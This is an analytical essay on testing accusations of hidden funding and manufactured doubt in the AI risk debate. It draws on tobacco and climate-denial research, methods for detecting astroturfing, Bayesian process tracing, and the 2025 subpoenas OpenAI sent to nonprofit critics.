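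The oil industry's files are less complete, but researchers have begun to search them in the same way. *INDRA* (2026) presents an AI tool for exploring tobacco, fossil fuel and chemical archives, where companies used code names and euphemisms for awkward subjects that the tool must handle. Its search of *Exxon Today*, an employee newsletter, found a coordinated campaign of climate denial from 1992 to 1998, between the Rio Earth Summit and the US fight over the Kyoto Protocol. Exxon's own scientists had been forecasting global warming since the late 1970s. As with tobacco, the case depends on comparing two sets of company papers.

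### Typologies of climate arguments

Social scientists usually have no such papers, so they study the arguments themselves. Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues (2020), in *Discourses of climate delay*, looked at people who accept that the climate is changing but argue for doing little about it. The researchers first listed the arguments they knew from their own work. They then refined the list with written testimony to the Massachusetts legislature and with news coverage from four countries. They ended up with twelve arguments in four groups, and each group answers "no" to a different question. Several arguments from the AI debate fit the same scheme:

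| Question | Climate arguments that answer "no" | Similar argument about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Is it our responsibility to act? | Consumers should change their habits; other countries emit more; others would take advantage of our restraint | China would keep building |
| Are transformative changes necessary? | Technology will solve it; fossil fuels are part of the solution; we already have ambitious targets; voluntary measures are enough | Better models will make AI safe; a voluntary accord is enough |
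| Is action worth the cost? | It would hurt the poor; it would threaten living standards; it must wait until nobody objects | Rules would ruin the industry |
| Is it still possible? | Society cannot change that much; it is too late | Nobody can stop AI now |

Fitting an argument into the table doesn't refute it. "China would keep building" has the same form as the excuse that other countries would burn whatever coal we leave in the ground, but its truth depends on China's plans and on what a treaty could enforce. Lamb and colleagues say that such arguments often contain partial truths and that people may make them in good faith. They chose not to attribute motives, and their method could not show how often people use each argument. In their view, an argument becomes a tactic of delay when it misrepresents the problem or treats action as impossible. Readers need to know the facts about the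 problem to judge whether an argument does either.

People who want action can cause delay too. Stern (2020), in *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay*, pointed out that some campaigners insist on transforming society and reject smaller steps. An AI risk critic who would accept only a worldwide halt could obstruct a useful testing law in the same way.

### Counting the attacks

Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, measured how common different arguments were in 255,449 documents published between 1998 and 2020 by 20 conservative think tanks and 33 blogs that reject mainstream climate science or policy. They sorted the claims into five families: warming isn't happening, humans aren't causing it, it isn't bad, the solutions won't work, and climate science or the climate movement can't be trusted.

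People had to label thousands of paragraphs by hand before a computer could learn the categories. Sixty undergraduates tried first, but their labels agreed only slightly more often than chance. The researchers then recruited 30 volunteers who help run a website that rebuts climate myths. These volunteers knew the subject but were not neutral, so the researchers hid who wrote each paragraph and had at least three people label it. In tests, the volunteers usually chose the right category of claim when a paragraph contained a contrarian one, but they were right only half the time when it contained none. People looking for denial evidently find some that isn't there, and anyone who codes the rhetoric of AI companies could make the same mistake.

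The finished classifier did better than that, scoring 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of its labels that were correct with the share of real claims it found. It was weaker on accusations that the climate movement is alarmist or corrupt, missing about four in ten, so the study probably undercounts them.

The share of attacks on scientists and campaigners varied by source and over time. On blogs, attacks on climate science and the people behind it were the largest category of claim throughout. Think tanks made these attacks about as often as they attacked climate policy until 2008, after which they attacked policy more. In the second quarter of 2009, when the House of Representatives narrowly passed a bill to cap carbon emissions, more than 40% of think tanks' claims were that climate policy does harm. From about 2005, think tanks also accused people of alarmism, bias and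 corruption more often, while doubts about models and data stayed at roughly a tenth of all claims. Skeptical Science summarises a later study of five million tweets from 2022, in which over half of the contrarian claims attacked scientists, activists or others involved in the climate debate.

Coan and colleagues also found that think tanks that got more of their money from ten central conservative donors devoted more of their claims to attacking climate science and the climate movement. For every extra ten percentage points of income from those donors, the share of such attacks was about four percentage points higher. Donors may have bought the message, or they may have picked groups that already agreed with them. The comparison covers only 14 think tanks and can't separate the two explanations. The researchers classified claims by their content and did not test whether they were true.

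### "Outside agitators"

The accusation that protesters are not speaking for themselves is much older than climate policy. In 1835 President Andrew Jackson asked Congress to ban the mailing of abolitionist pamphlets to the South, because he thought they would incite slaves to revolt. He seems not to have considered that enslaved people might object to slavery without outsiders prompting them.

In April 1963 eight white clergymen in Birmingham, Alabama, published a letter blaming the city's civil rights demonstrations partly on "outsiders". They meant, among others, Martin Luther King Jr., who lived in Atlanta. King replied in his "Letter from Birmingham Jail" that a local civil rights group had invited him, which anyone could check. He also argued that nobody who lives in the United States is an outsider anywhere in it, so the charge would not have mattered even if it had been accurate.

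The FBI suspected that communists were directing King. It had some reason to investigate, since King's adviser Stanley Levison had been involved in the Communist Party's finances in the early 1950s. But in 1976, a Senate committee that examined the FBI's conduct reported that it had seen no evidence that Levison, or a second adviser under suspicion, had tried to use the civil rights movement to advance the party's plans.

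Officials still blame outsiders before they have the facts. During the unrest after George Floyd's murder in May 2020, Governor Tim Walz of Minnesota estimated that about 80% of those causing destruction in Minneapolis came from outside the state. Jail records soon showed that most of the people police arrested lived in Minnesota.

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum's remark that opposition to data centers is "not organic and local" belongs to this tradition. That is a good reason to ask him for evidence, though it doesn't make him wrong. Outsiders do sometimes join local campaigns. Hundreds of northern students openly went to Mississippi in the summer of 1964 to help register Black voters, but Black Mississippians had wanted the vote long before the students arrived. Someone who blames outsiders therefore has to show that local people would not have protested without them, which is much harder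 than showing that outsiders were there.

### Skepticism about AI risk

Doubt about AI risk can be an honest attempt to understand the subject or a means to some other end, such as avoiding regulation, and sometimes it is both. Until about 2018 most of it looked honest. Skeptics ran no advertising campaigns, and much of the argument took place in academic journals. When the computer scientist Oren Etzioni published an article containing a comparison of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warns about superintelligence, to Donald Trump, he added a postscript apologising for the personal attack. Some researchers did have another motive, because they feared that talk of superintelligence would cause another collapse in AI funding, as exaggerated promises had before.

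Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks AI is very dangerous, collected skeptics' insults in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). They had called safety researchers "megalomaniacal", "alchemists" and "AI weenies". He also compared doubt about AI risk with other kinds of scientific skepticism, analysed its causes and suggested ways to reduce it among AI researchers. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sorted the skeptics' views "by the type of mistaken thinking involved". Sorting them this way assumes that the skeptics are wrong, so the result is a useful catalogue of objections but isn't evidence against them. A catalogue of "doomer" errors would have the same limitation as evidence about the danger.

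*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which the AI experts who knew least about safety research also worried least about catastrophe. The paper likens skepticism about AI safety to the skepticism that delayed climate policy. Ignorance may well explain some of the doubt, but worried people have more reason to read about safety, so the worry may come before the knowledge. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) avoids this problem by reconstructing three common objections in their most plausible form and assessing those. It says that it hardly matters who makes the arguments.

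### Coding what AI companies say

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 apply the climate researchers' methods to the AI industry. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) labelled the individual sentences of two essays or book chapters by each of seven technology leaders, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and the investor Marc Andreessen. The labels included "dismissal", which covers rejecting a concern as ignorance or fear-mongering without refuting it, and "deflection", which covers changing the subject, shifting the blame or attacking the critic.

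The leaders differed widely. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* was the most dismissive and acknowledged no concerns. In the other 13 texts, the leaders acknowledged risks but then managed or justified them in a way that favoured technology. Amodei's remarks on Anthropic's safety policy were the most critical of faith in technology.

Pérez-Urbina's scoring gives a reasoned counterargument the same weight as an attack on the critic and counts both as signs of excessive trust in technology, which is a serious flaw for anyone who wants to tell an argument from an evasion. He also reports a surge after the launch of ChatGPT, because four of the five texts that did most to marginalise concerns appeared then. But ten of the 14 texts date from that period, so about four of the five would be expected to by chance. He left out short posts and most speeches, where many accusations about funding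 appear.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) codes the "Oversight of AI" hearings that the US Senate held in 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses often presented AI as unavoidable. William Dally of Nvidia told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", which would count as surrender in Lamb and colleagues' scheme. His reason was that anyone can obtain published algorithms and send software around the world. This is a good argument against recalling programs that are already public, but a much weaker one against limits on the next generation of models, which need huge data centers.

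In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 ways companies can bend regulation to their own interests, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. Companies and governments most often justified these moves by saying that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, or that the national interest requires light regulation. They say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and their total depends on what journalists chose to report. The claim that regulation stifles innovation may also be true of a particular rule.

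Regulatory capture can weaken rules as well as produce the stricter ones that David Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts, who worried mainly that industry influence would leave the United States with weak rules, lopsided ones or none. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, and ten named influence over academic research.

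Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing what institutions said with what turned out to be true. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, they traced 43 disputes in which people made demands of those who build or use an AI system, and found six kinds of response, from denying responsibility to promising a fix later. Some institutions denied the harm by attacking the complainant's credibility. When a user complained about the chatbot of NEDA, an American eating disorder charity, a NEDA vice-president accused her of making it up. The charity acknowledged the problem only after public scrutiny and evidence that confirmed her account.

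Researchers can say that the denial in such cases was false because the outcome is known. They can't yet do the same for denials of warnings about catastrophe. The 2023 open letter calling for a pause is one of the 43 cases, and Pi and colleagues attribute its failure partly to the harm not having happened and partly to the threat the letter posed to the industry's commercial plans.

### Who pays the professors?

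Abdalla and Abdalla applied the tobacco comparison to AI research. They looked up computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley and recorded whether each had ever received money from a large technology company. Among those who had written on AI ethics and whose history was clear, 58% had received research funding or an award directly. Including student funding and past jobs, such as internships, raised the figure to 97%, or 32 of 33.

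The 97% figure excludes professors whose records were incomplete and showed no tie, which pushes the percentage up. A single grant or internship was enough to count a professor as connected, but counting one as unconnected required a complete record with neither. If we include the excluded professors, at least 32 of 49 had a tie, or 65%, which is still high.

Abdalla and Abdalla argue that money can influence research without anyone intending it. They don't claim that technology companies set out to corrupt anyone. They point out that we know the cigarette makers' intentions only because of litigation, and that nobody has comparable files from technology companies. Whether sponsored studies reach different conclusions is a separate question, which researchers have tested mostly in medicine.

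Researchers have noted that when the nonprofit Campaign for Accountability criticised Google, the company questioned its work because Oracle, a competitor, had funded it. By that reasoning, Google's funding is also a reason to doubt the professors who receive it. OpenAI's lawyers took a similar approach to the company's critics in 2025.

### Does the tobacco comparison work for AI?

People with opposing views of AI risk can all use this history. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) uses it against those who want to wait for more evidence before regulating. The paper describes a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that runs from tobacco to climate change, and mixes quotations from AI commentators with some from defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels so that readers can try to tell them apart. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that AI companies themselves feed the panic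 about AI, partly because it diverts attention from the harm they already do. On that view, frightening predictions help AI companies much as research on pet birds helped cigarette makers. In a 2023 essay, Andreessen used a comparison from Prohibition to divide supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "bootleggers", who profit from the rules.

The guessing game in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* is clever, but it tests only whether the sentences sound alike. A cigarette company that said "We need more research" in 1969 was being dishonest because it already knew what the research showed, but an AI researcher who says the same thing today may be right. The paper makes a stronger point when it notes that the companies facing regulation also do much of the research regulators would rely on, which is a problem even if all their researchers are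 honest.

The evidence on AI risk is also much less settled than the evidence on smoking was. By 1964, when the US Surgeon General published his report on smoking, studies had followed hundreds of thousands of men, and the smokers had died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of the non-smokers. No one can do such a study of an AI catastrophe before it happens. AI researchers disagree sharply about its probability, and many of those who know the systems best work for the companies that build them, whereas doctors outside the tobacco industry could study smokers for themselves. This disagreement doesn't show that the risk is small, but it does mean that people who question the risk can't be accused of manufacturing doubt about a settled question.

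The most obvious difference from the tobacco industry is that some AI companies warn about their own products. No cigarette company's chief executive in the 1950s told the public that his product might kill everyone. When several Anthropic employees said something close to that about AI, an outside skeptic, Newport, replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is able to build a superintelligence. A company may still have selfish reasons to sound worried, as oil companies have reasons to advertise their concern for the environment. But if denying a danger and announcing it both count as signs of the tobacco strategy, the comparison can't be used to distinguish an honest company from a dishonest one.

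The comparison with tobacco works better for harm that has already happened, because a company may then hold records that contradict its public statements. OpenAI's departure agreements were a small example, because Altman's signature on company papers weakened his denial. The reported warnings to OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring could become a larger one. If internal messages confirm the warnings, and if the company was telling outsiders at the time that its monitoring was sound, the comparison would no longer depend on how anyone worded their arguments.

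## How can a claim of hidden funding be tested?

When Interior Secretary Doug Burgum blamed foreign dark money for some of the opposition to data centers, he made several claims at once. Somebody abroad had to pay, the payer had to hide, and the money had to produce opposition that wouldn't otherwise exist. Most hidden-funding claims bundle separate claims together like this, and a reader can test them by taking them apart. A complete claim has five links:

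| Link | What the accuser has to show | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Money, or something else of value, went from the payer to the speaker | Tax returns, election and lobbying filings, bank records |
| Concealment | The payer or the speaker hid the source | The speaker's own disclosures, foreign-agent registrations |
| Direction | The payer shaped what the speaker said, or when | Contracts, emails, testimony |
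| Reach | The message got to real people | Account and engagement data |
| Effect | Opinion or policy changed because of the message | Polls over time, voting records |

Some accusations don't need all five links. If a columnist secretly takes a company's money to write what it wants, that is a scandal even if nobody reads the column. But the claim that hidden money explains why the public worries about AI requires all five to be true, which makes it less likely than it looks. If each link had a 70% chance of being true given that the earlier ones were, the chance of all five would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

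Payment is usually the easiest part of a funding claim to prove, so accusers often treat it as proof of the rest. David Sacks did this when he blamed published grants for the public's doubts about AI. AI risk critics do the same when they learn that a technology company once funded a professor and conclude that it bought the professor's opinions. Denials can be just as incomplete, because a group that has taken no money from a company may still let the company write its press releases.

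### Records of money

Most American nonprofits file a yearly tax return, Form 990, which anyone can read. It shows a group's income, its spending, its top staff's pay, and which American organisations received its larger grants. The public copy usually omits donors' names. Private foundations have to name theirs, but since 2020 advocacy groups have not had to name donors even to the tax authorities. To find out who funds a group, a reader therefore needs to search the returns of likely donors as well as the group's own. This fails if the donor gave through a donor-advised fund (an account at a charity, which makes the grant in its own name) or a private company, which files no public return.

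The returns are also slow. With the usual extension, a group can wait until November 2027 to report a payment it received in January 2026, so nobody could have used Form 990 to check the accusations of September 2026 when they were made.

Election filings are faster. Super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates, must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission. But a named donor can be a nonprofit that doesn't name its own donors, which is one way dark money enters campaigns. If a super PAC receives money in the last two weeks before an election, voters learn who gave it only after they have voted. Lobbying reports come out every quarter and show who paid a lobbyist, how much and on what subject. They cover contacts with officials, so a company can spend millions stirring up the public without reporting it there.

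Under the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government, company or other foreign client generally have to register with the Justice Department and disclose their contracts and payments. The system relies on agents reporting themselves, which covert ones don't do. The threat of prosecution also weakened in February 2025, when Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the act only for conduct that resembles traditional espionage. A missing registration is therefore very weak evidence that no foreign money is involved.

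These filings show little about what a payer asked for. Emails and contracts can show that, but outsiders mostly see them through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant documents. The tobacco files came out this way. But someone has to sue first, and courts often keep the documents confidential. A company can also use discovery to burden its critics, as several nonprofits accused OpenAI of doing in 2025.

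Showing how many people a campaign reached, and whether it changed their opinions, takes other kinds of evidence. Platforms count views, shares and followers, but fake accounts can inflate all three by following one another and sharing one another's posts. Repeated polls can show whether opinion moved before or after the campaign began. If it moved before, the campaign didn't start the change, but even a later shift may have had another cause, such as a rise in electricity bills. The best evidence compares people who saw the campaign with similar people who didn't, but accusers rarely have such a comparison.

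### How do researchers detect coordinated accounts?

Astroturfing is a centrally organised campaign whose participants pose as ordinary citizens acting on their own. Researchers who look for it on social media seldom know for certain which accounts were fake, so they usually can't check whether their methods work. A South Korean court case gave them a chance to check.

Before South Korea's presidential election in December 2012, agents of its National Intelligence Service used false Twitter identities to support the conservative candidate, Park Geun-hye. Eight days before the vote, an opposition politician found one of the agents in an office that the service used for the campaign. The agent locked herself in for more than 40 hours and deleted over 180 files, but prosecutors still found emails with account names, passwords and instructions.

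Keller, Schoch and colleagues (2019), in *Political Astroturfing on Twitter*, took the 1,008 account names in the court papers, which belonged to 716 accounts, and searched for them in a 10% sample of the world's tweets from June to December 2012. They found 702 accounts that had posted about 195,000 tweets. They then tested whether groups of accounts behaved too much alike, whereas earlier researchers had mostly tested whether a single account behaved like a robot. People who tweet for a salary have little reason to be original, and they copy and paste because a supervisor can easily count their posts but can't easily judge whether each fake citizen is convincing.

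The agents' accounts fitted this description. They tweeted mostly in office hours and much less at weekends, when ordinary users were busiest. Of their roughly 100,000 original tweets, about 45,000 appeared on more than one of their accounts, usually within a minute of each other. Keller and colleagues call this co-tweeting. They also looked for co-retweeting, where two accounts share the same third-party post within a minute, and for accounts that mostly retweeted known agents.

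The researchers used these three signs to identify 834 more suspects (the paper's introduction gives 921). Like the agents, the suspects were active during office hours, and they used much the same political vocabulary. Fewer than 10% of them were still active when the researchers checked years later, compared with 40% of a random sample of users. This is good evidence that most of the suspects belonged to the campaign, but it doesn't prove that any particular one did. Most of the suspects came from a single cluster of 730 co-tweeting accounts, only 68 of which were on the court's list.

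*Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger test of the method, on campaigns that Twitter had exposed. Co-tweeting and co-retweeting caught 74% of the accounts in an average campaign. In Russia's campaign aimed at Americans, they caught more than 80% and wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary users. The comparison was demanding because the researchers had matched the fake accounts with real people who tweeted about as often, including some from the same country who used the same hashtags. A genuine German campaign for vaccination showed no more coordination than random users did. Twitter may have found the campaigns by a similar method, which would make the results look better than they are. The South Korean accounts don't have this problem because their names came from the agents' own computers.

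A method for detecting fake accounts can flag more real people than fakes, even if it wrongly flags only 1% of real people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 accounts are discussing data centers and 500 of them are fake. A method that catches 80% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the real accounts will flag 400 fakes and 995 real people. If someone published the flagged accounts as a list of foreign agents, about seven in ten entries would be wrong.

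Schoch and colleagues found that retweeting was the least reliable of the three signs, because people who agree with each other share the same posts without anyone telling them to. The fast spread of Jacob Coxon's posts, which Parker Thayer found suspicious, may be an example. Coordination also doesn't prove payment, since volunteers who all paste in a charity's suggested message will look coordinated. Other evidence is needed to show who, if anyone, paid them.

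The method also misses campaigns, probably more now than in 2012. Yang, Paudel and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated link sharing on Facebook*, point out that the timing of posts, which many detection methods depend on, is "trivially easy to change". They instead look for regularities in how fast and how often accounts share links. Wording is now easy to change too. In 2019 Keller and colleagues wrote that convincing automated accounts either didn't exist or were difficult to program, but a language model can now write a different post for every account at almost no cost.

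South Korea's campaign also shows that a paid, covert operation can have little visible effect. The court papers documented payment, concealment and direction. State employees received their tasks at daily meetings, then posted from internet cafes to hide their location. But known and suspected accounts wrote little more than 1% of the original tweets in the sample, and about 40% of the known accounts' retweets came from inside the campaign. Keller and colleagues saw no sign that the agents had changed what other people talked about, but could not measure any effect on the election.

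### Is the concern paid for or sincere?

Someone who speaks only for money should behave differently from someone who would have spoken anyway. The easiest test is to look at what the person said before receiving the money. If a scientist published the same warning five years before her first grant, she did not get it from the donor. The donor may have chosen her because of it, as conservative donors may have chosen the think tanks that attacked climate science. The money still matters because it can amplify her existing opinion, for example by paying for an institute with a press office.

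Accusers should also look at people who get no money. If they know as much as the paid ones and are just as worried, payment isn't needed to explain the worry. The 2024 survey of AI researchers, most of whom have no ties to companies, provides such evidence for worry about extinction. This evidence is weaker because we don't know where the respondents got their views, and an unpaid person can pick up an opinion from a paid campaign.

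A statement that hurts the alleged funder is evidence that the speaker is independent. Evan Hubinger, for example, has said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, which Anthropic would seem to have little reason to pay him to say. Critics who reply that frightening talk is good for business need to say in advance what kind of statement would hurt the funder.

The most revealing evidence is often how people behave after the money stops. When the South Korean operation was discovered on 11 December, the agents' tweets dropped suddenly, even though ordinary users were tweeting more about the approaching election. Sincere supporters of Park would have had good reason to continue. Organisations are harder to judge, because a sincere charity also has to close when it can't pay its staff. A better test for them is whether former staff still hold the same views in their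 next jobs.

AI risk skeptics should face the same questions. Yann LeCun rejected the idea of a machine takeover in 2019, well before the AI company he now runs existed, so that company can't be the source of his opinion. But he already worked for Facebook then, so a full check would have to go back further.

### Hoop tests and smoking guns

These pieces of evidence differ in strength, and two questions from the political scientist Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to critical thinking, research, data and theory* help sort them. For anything a theory predicts, how certain is it that we would see it if the theory were true, and could anything else explain it?

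A *hoop test* checks a prediction that is certain but not unique. A murder suspect who was out of town on the day of the murder is innocent, but being in town doesn't make a suspect guilty. A *smoking-gun test* checks a prediction that is unique but not certain. A suspect found holding a smoking gun moments after the shot is very probably guilty, but most murderers aren't caught that way, so not being found with a gun doesn't clear a suspect. Some evidence is decisive both ways, such as clear film of a bank robber's face. Most evidence is what Van Evera calls a straw in the wind, which isn't decisive either way by itself.

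Suppose the claim is that a company founded a protest group. The company must have existed, and had some way to pay, before the group began. This is a hoop test, so failing it rules the claim out, but passing it doesn't prove the claim. A contract that sets out what the group has to post would be a smoking gun. Accusers often treat a passed hoop test as a smoking gun when they show that a billionaire had the money and a motive, although many billionaires who didn't fund such a group had both.

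Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, warns against taking the four categories too rigidly, and probability gives a finer scale. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence makes no difference, and a ratio below 1 counts against the claim. Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, gives the example of a theory with a 40% chance of being true. We would find a smoking gun 20% of the time if the theory is true and 5% of the time if it is false. Finding it has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the theory's probability to 73%, while failing to find it lowers the probability only to 36%.

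With more than one piece of evidence, it is easier to work with odds:

final odds = starting odds × first likelihood ratio × second likelihood ratio

The town and all the numbers in this example are invented. A residents' group in Millbrook is campaigning against a data center. The group's opponents claim that a rival developer secretly pays it and tells it what to say. Experience of similar accusations suggests that about one in ten is true, so the starting odds are 1 to 9 before two documents turn up.

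| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| The group's leaflet copies three paragraphs from the developer's unpublished memo | 30% | 3% | 10 | 10 to 9 | 53% |
| Minutes show that the founders made the same objections two years before the developer came to the area | 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 2 to 9 | 18% |

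The leaflet is close to a smoking gun, though an employee could have leaked the memo. The minutes are close to a failed hoop test, but a developer could have looked for a group that already agreed with it. Based on the leaflet alone, the accusation is more likely true than not. Adding the minutes makes it probably false, though still more likely than it was before either document was considered.

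The answer depends heavily on the starting odds. A person who began at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, would multiply those odds by 10 and by 0.2 and finish at 2 to 1, or 67%. Two reasonable people can therefore read the same documents and disagree until somebody finds stronger evidence. Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, whereas a second leaflet copied from the same memo would add almost nothing.

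Few people would do this calculation for a newspaper article, and the numbers can seem more precise than they are. It is useful mainly because it requires accusers to estimate how likely the evidence would be if the accusation were false, which they seldom do. It also exposes overconfidence. Anyone who goes from 10% to 95% sure because of one document is treating that document as 171 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

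### When do conspiracy claims deserve belief?

"Conspiracy theory" is usually an insult, but philosophers also use the term neutrally. In *The applied epistemology of conspiracy theories*, Dentith and Keeley count any plan as a conspiracy if the people behind it have a goal and make some effort to keep the public from noticing it. Secret payments to activists and surprise parties both fit this definition, but a grant that a foundation announces on its website does not.

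Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, concluded that no rule lets us dismiss bad conspiracy theories without investigating them, as David Hume had tried to do with reports of miracles. He listed the typical features of such theories: they contradict an official account, assume wicked intentions, connect events that seem unrelated, describe closely guarded secrets, and rely on stray facts that the official account leaves unexplained. But the Watergate scandal and the Iran–Contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials secretly funded Nicaraguan rebels, were real and had all of these features.

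Philosophers who agree with him are called particularists, because they want to judge each theory on its own evidence. Generalists think conspiracy theories as a class deserve suspicion, and some argue that believers tend to hold on to them long after their predictions have failed. Karl Popper, an early critic of such theories, accepted that conspiracies happen but thought that few succeed, because events rarely turn out as anyone intends (the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* summarises his view). South Korea's Twitter campaign fits Popper's description, since it was a real conspiracy but seems to have achieved very little.

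Part of the dispute is about starting odds. Dentith (2016) argues in *When inferring to a conspiracy might be the best explanation* that conspiracies look rare partly because of how people define them. If a plot stops counting as a conspiracy once it is exposed, few proven examples remain. Dentith and Keeley also cite the philosopher Lee Basham, who compares two families, one open and affectionate and the other with a long history of lies. A rumour of a secret deserves more attention in the second family. By the same reasoning, a claim that an industry is secretly paying its defenders should start with higher odds if the industry has done it before, as tobacco companies have. The particularists have the better argument here, because low starting odds justify asking for strong evidence but don't justify ignoring it.

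Keeley argues that a conspiracy theory becomes unbelievable as it requires us to distrust more and more people. His example is the theory that agents of one federal bureau knew in advance about the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 and covered it up. When the FBI investigated and reported no such thing, believers had to add the FBI to the plot, and then the journalists who hadn't exposed it. Keeley thinks this is a bigger problem than the common complaint that conspiracy theories can't be proved wrong, because investigators, unlike physicists, may be studying something that is trying to mislead them. Richard Nixon did try to mislead investigators, and anyone who had dropped the Watergate story when the early evidence looked poor would have missed a real conspiracy.

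One practical test of a claim about secret funding is to count the people who would have to stay silent. A secret payment from one donor to one group requires silence from perhaps half a dozen people, which is quite possible. A scheme to pay most of the researchers who worry about AI would require silence from thousands, many of whom compete with each other for jobs and attention. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* (2020) makes the same point about ambitious plots in general. Accusers should become less confident as their theory has to include more people, such as the auditors and then the judge.

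If finding a record of payment would make an accusation of hidden funding more likely, then a search that finds no record must make it less likely, at least slightly. Concealment can explain why the drop is small, but it can't make the accusation more likely. Keeley therefore goes too far in writing that conspiracy theorists are entitled to count a lack of evidence in their favour because conspirators hide things.

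How much a failed search should lower confidence in the claim depends on how likely the search was to find the funding. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, a British guide for education researchers, borrows the example of feeling in your pocket for change. If you feel nothing, you can be confident there are no coins, because you would have noticed them. Finding no secret foreign payment on Form 990 is much weaker evidence, since the form would hardly ever show one. If investigators obtain all of a group's bank records and find no unexplained income, the accusation has lost most of its support. Historians have the same argument about the Spanish-American War of 1898. Some think American leaders plotted it to seize the Philippines, although no such plan appears in their diaries, letters or official archives. Whether this refutes the theory depends on how likely the plotters were to write the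 plan down.

Destroyed evidence is a stronger reason for suspicion than missing evidence. The South Korean agent who deleted 180 files behind a locked door gave investigators good reason to be suspicious, because people with nothing to hide rarely do that. Disappearing messages on Signal are much weaker evidence. An accuser who points to a gap in the records should therefore be able to show that someone destroyed the missing records, or name a record that would settle the matter if investigators found nothing in it.

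## Did Elon Musk or other rivals fund OpenAI's critics?

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. He put in $38 million over its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and left the board in February 2018. A year later OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit controlled and which could pay its investors only up to a fixed limit. By early 2025 OpenAI wanted to end the nonprofit's control and turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, which seeks profit but must also pursue a stated public purpose. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of the year to receive all of a $40 billion investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank.

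Charities and AI safety groups objected to OpenAI's restructuring because its nonprofit existed to serve the public and would lose power and money to private investors. Musk objected too, but by then he owned a competitor, xAI. He had sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in 2024, accusing them of straying from their founding mission, and in February 2025 he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI, which turned the offer down. In March, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt the restructuring because Musk hadn't shown that he was likely to win. Fortune (2025) reported that she still offered an early trial "given the public interest at stake".

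On 9 April OpenAI countersued, accusing Musk of trying "every tool available" to harm it. It listed press attacks, posts to his more than 200 million followers, a pretextual demand for company records, harassing lawsuits and a "sham bid". It did not list secret payments to nonprofits. Gonzalez Rogers let the counterclaims go ahead in August, according to BNN Bloomberg (2025). To do so, she had to decide only whether the conduct OpenAI alleged would be unlawful if it had happened. *Sam Altman finally stood up to Elon Musk* reports that she complained of the "gamesmanship of both sides".

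The counterclaims gave OpenAI a legal reason to collect evidence about Musk's campaign, even from people outside the case. That summer it began sending its critics subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony.

### The seven nonprofits

Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, counted at least seven nonprofits that had disclosed a subpoena by 20 October 2025. OpenAI had reason to be annoyed with all of them, but they had little else in common.

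| Nonprofit | What it is | What it had done |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | AI policy group with three full-time staff | Filed a brief in Musk's case; worked on SB 53, California's AI safety law; joined open letters on the restructuring |
| The Midas Project | One-man watchdog run by Tyler Johnston | Co-published *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report; organised an open letter with over 10,000 signatures |
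| San Francisco Foundation | Charity that makes grants in the Bay Area | Asked California's attorney general to protect the OpenAI nonprofit's assets |
| Ekō | International campaign group | Ran a petition to protect OpenAI's nonprofit mission |
| Future of Life Institute | Nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI | Published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | Legal advocacy group | Worked on "Not For Private Gain", an open letter against the restructuring |
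| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) | Advocacy group with anonymous backers | Supported AB 501, a California bill that might have blocked the restructuring |

In early August, a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, with a subpoena during dinner. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) notes that OpenAI served two subpoenas, one on Encode and one on Calvin personally. Johnston also received two 15-page subpoenas, through an Oklahoma firm called Smoking Gun Investigations.

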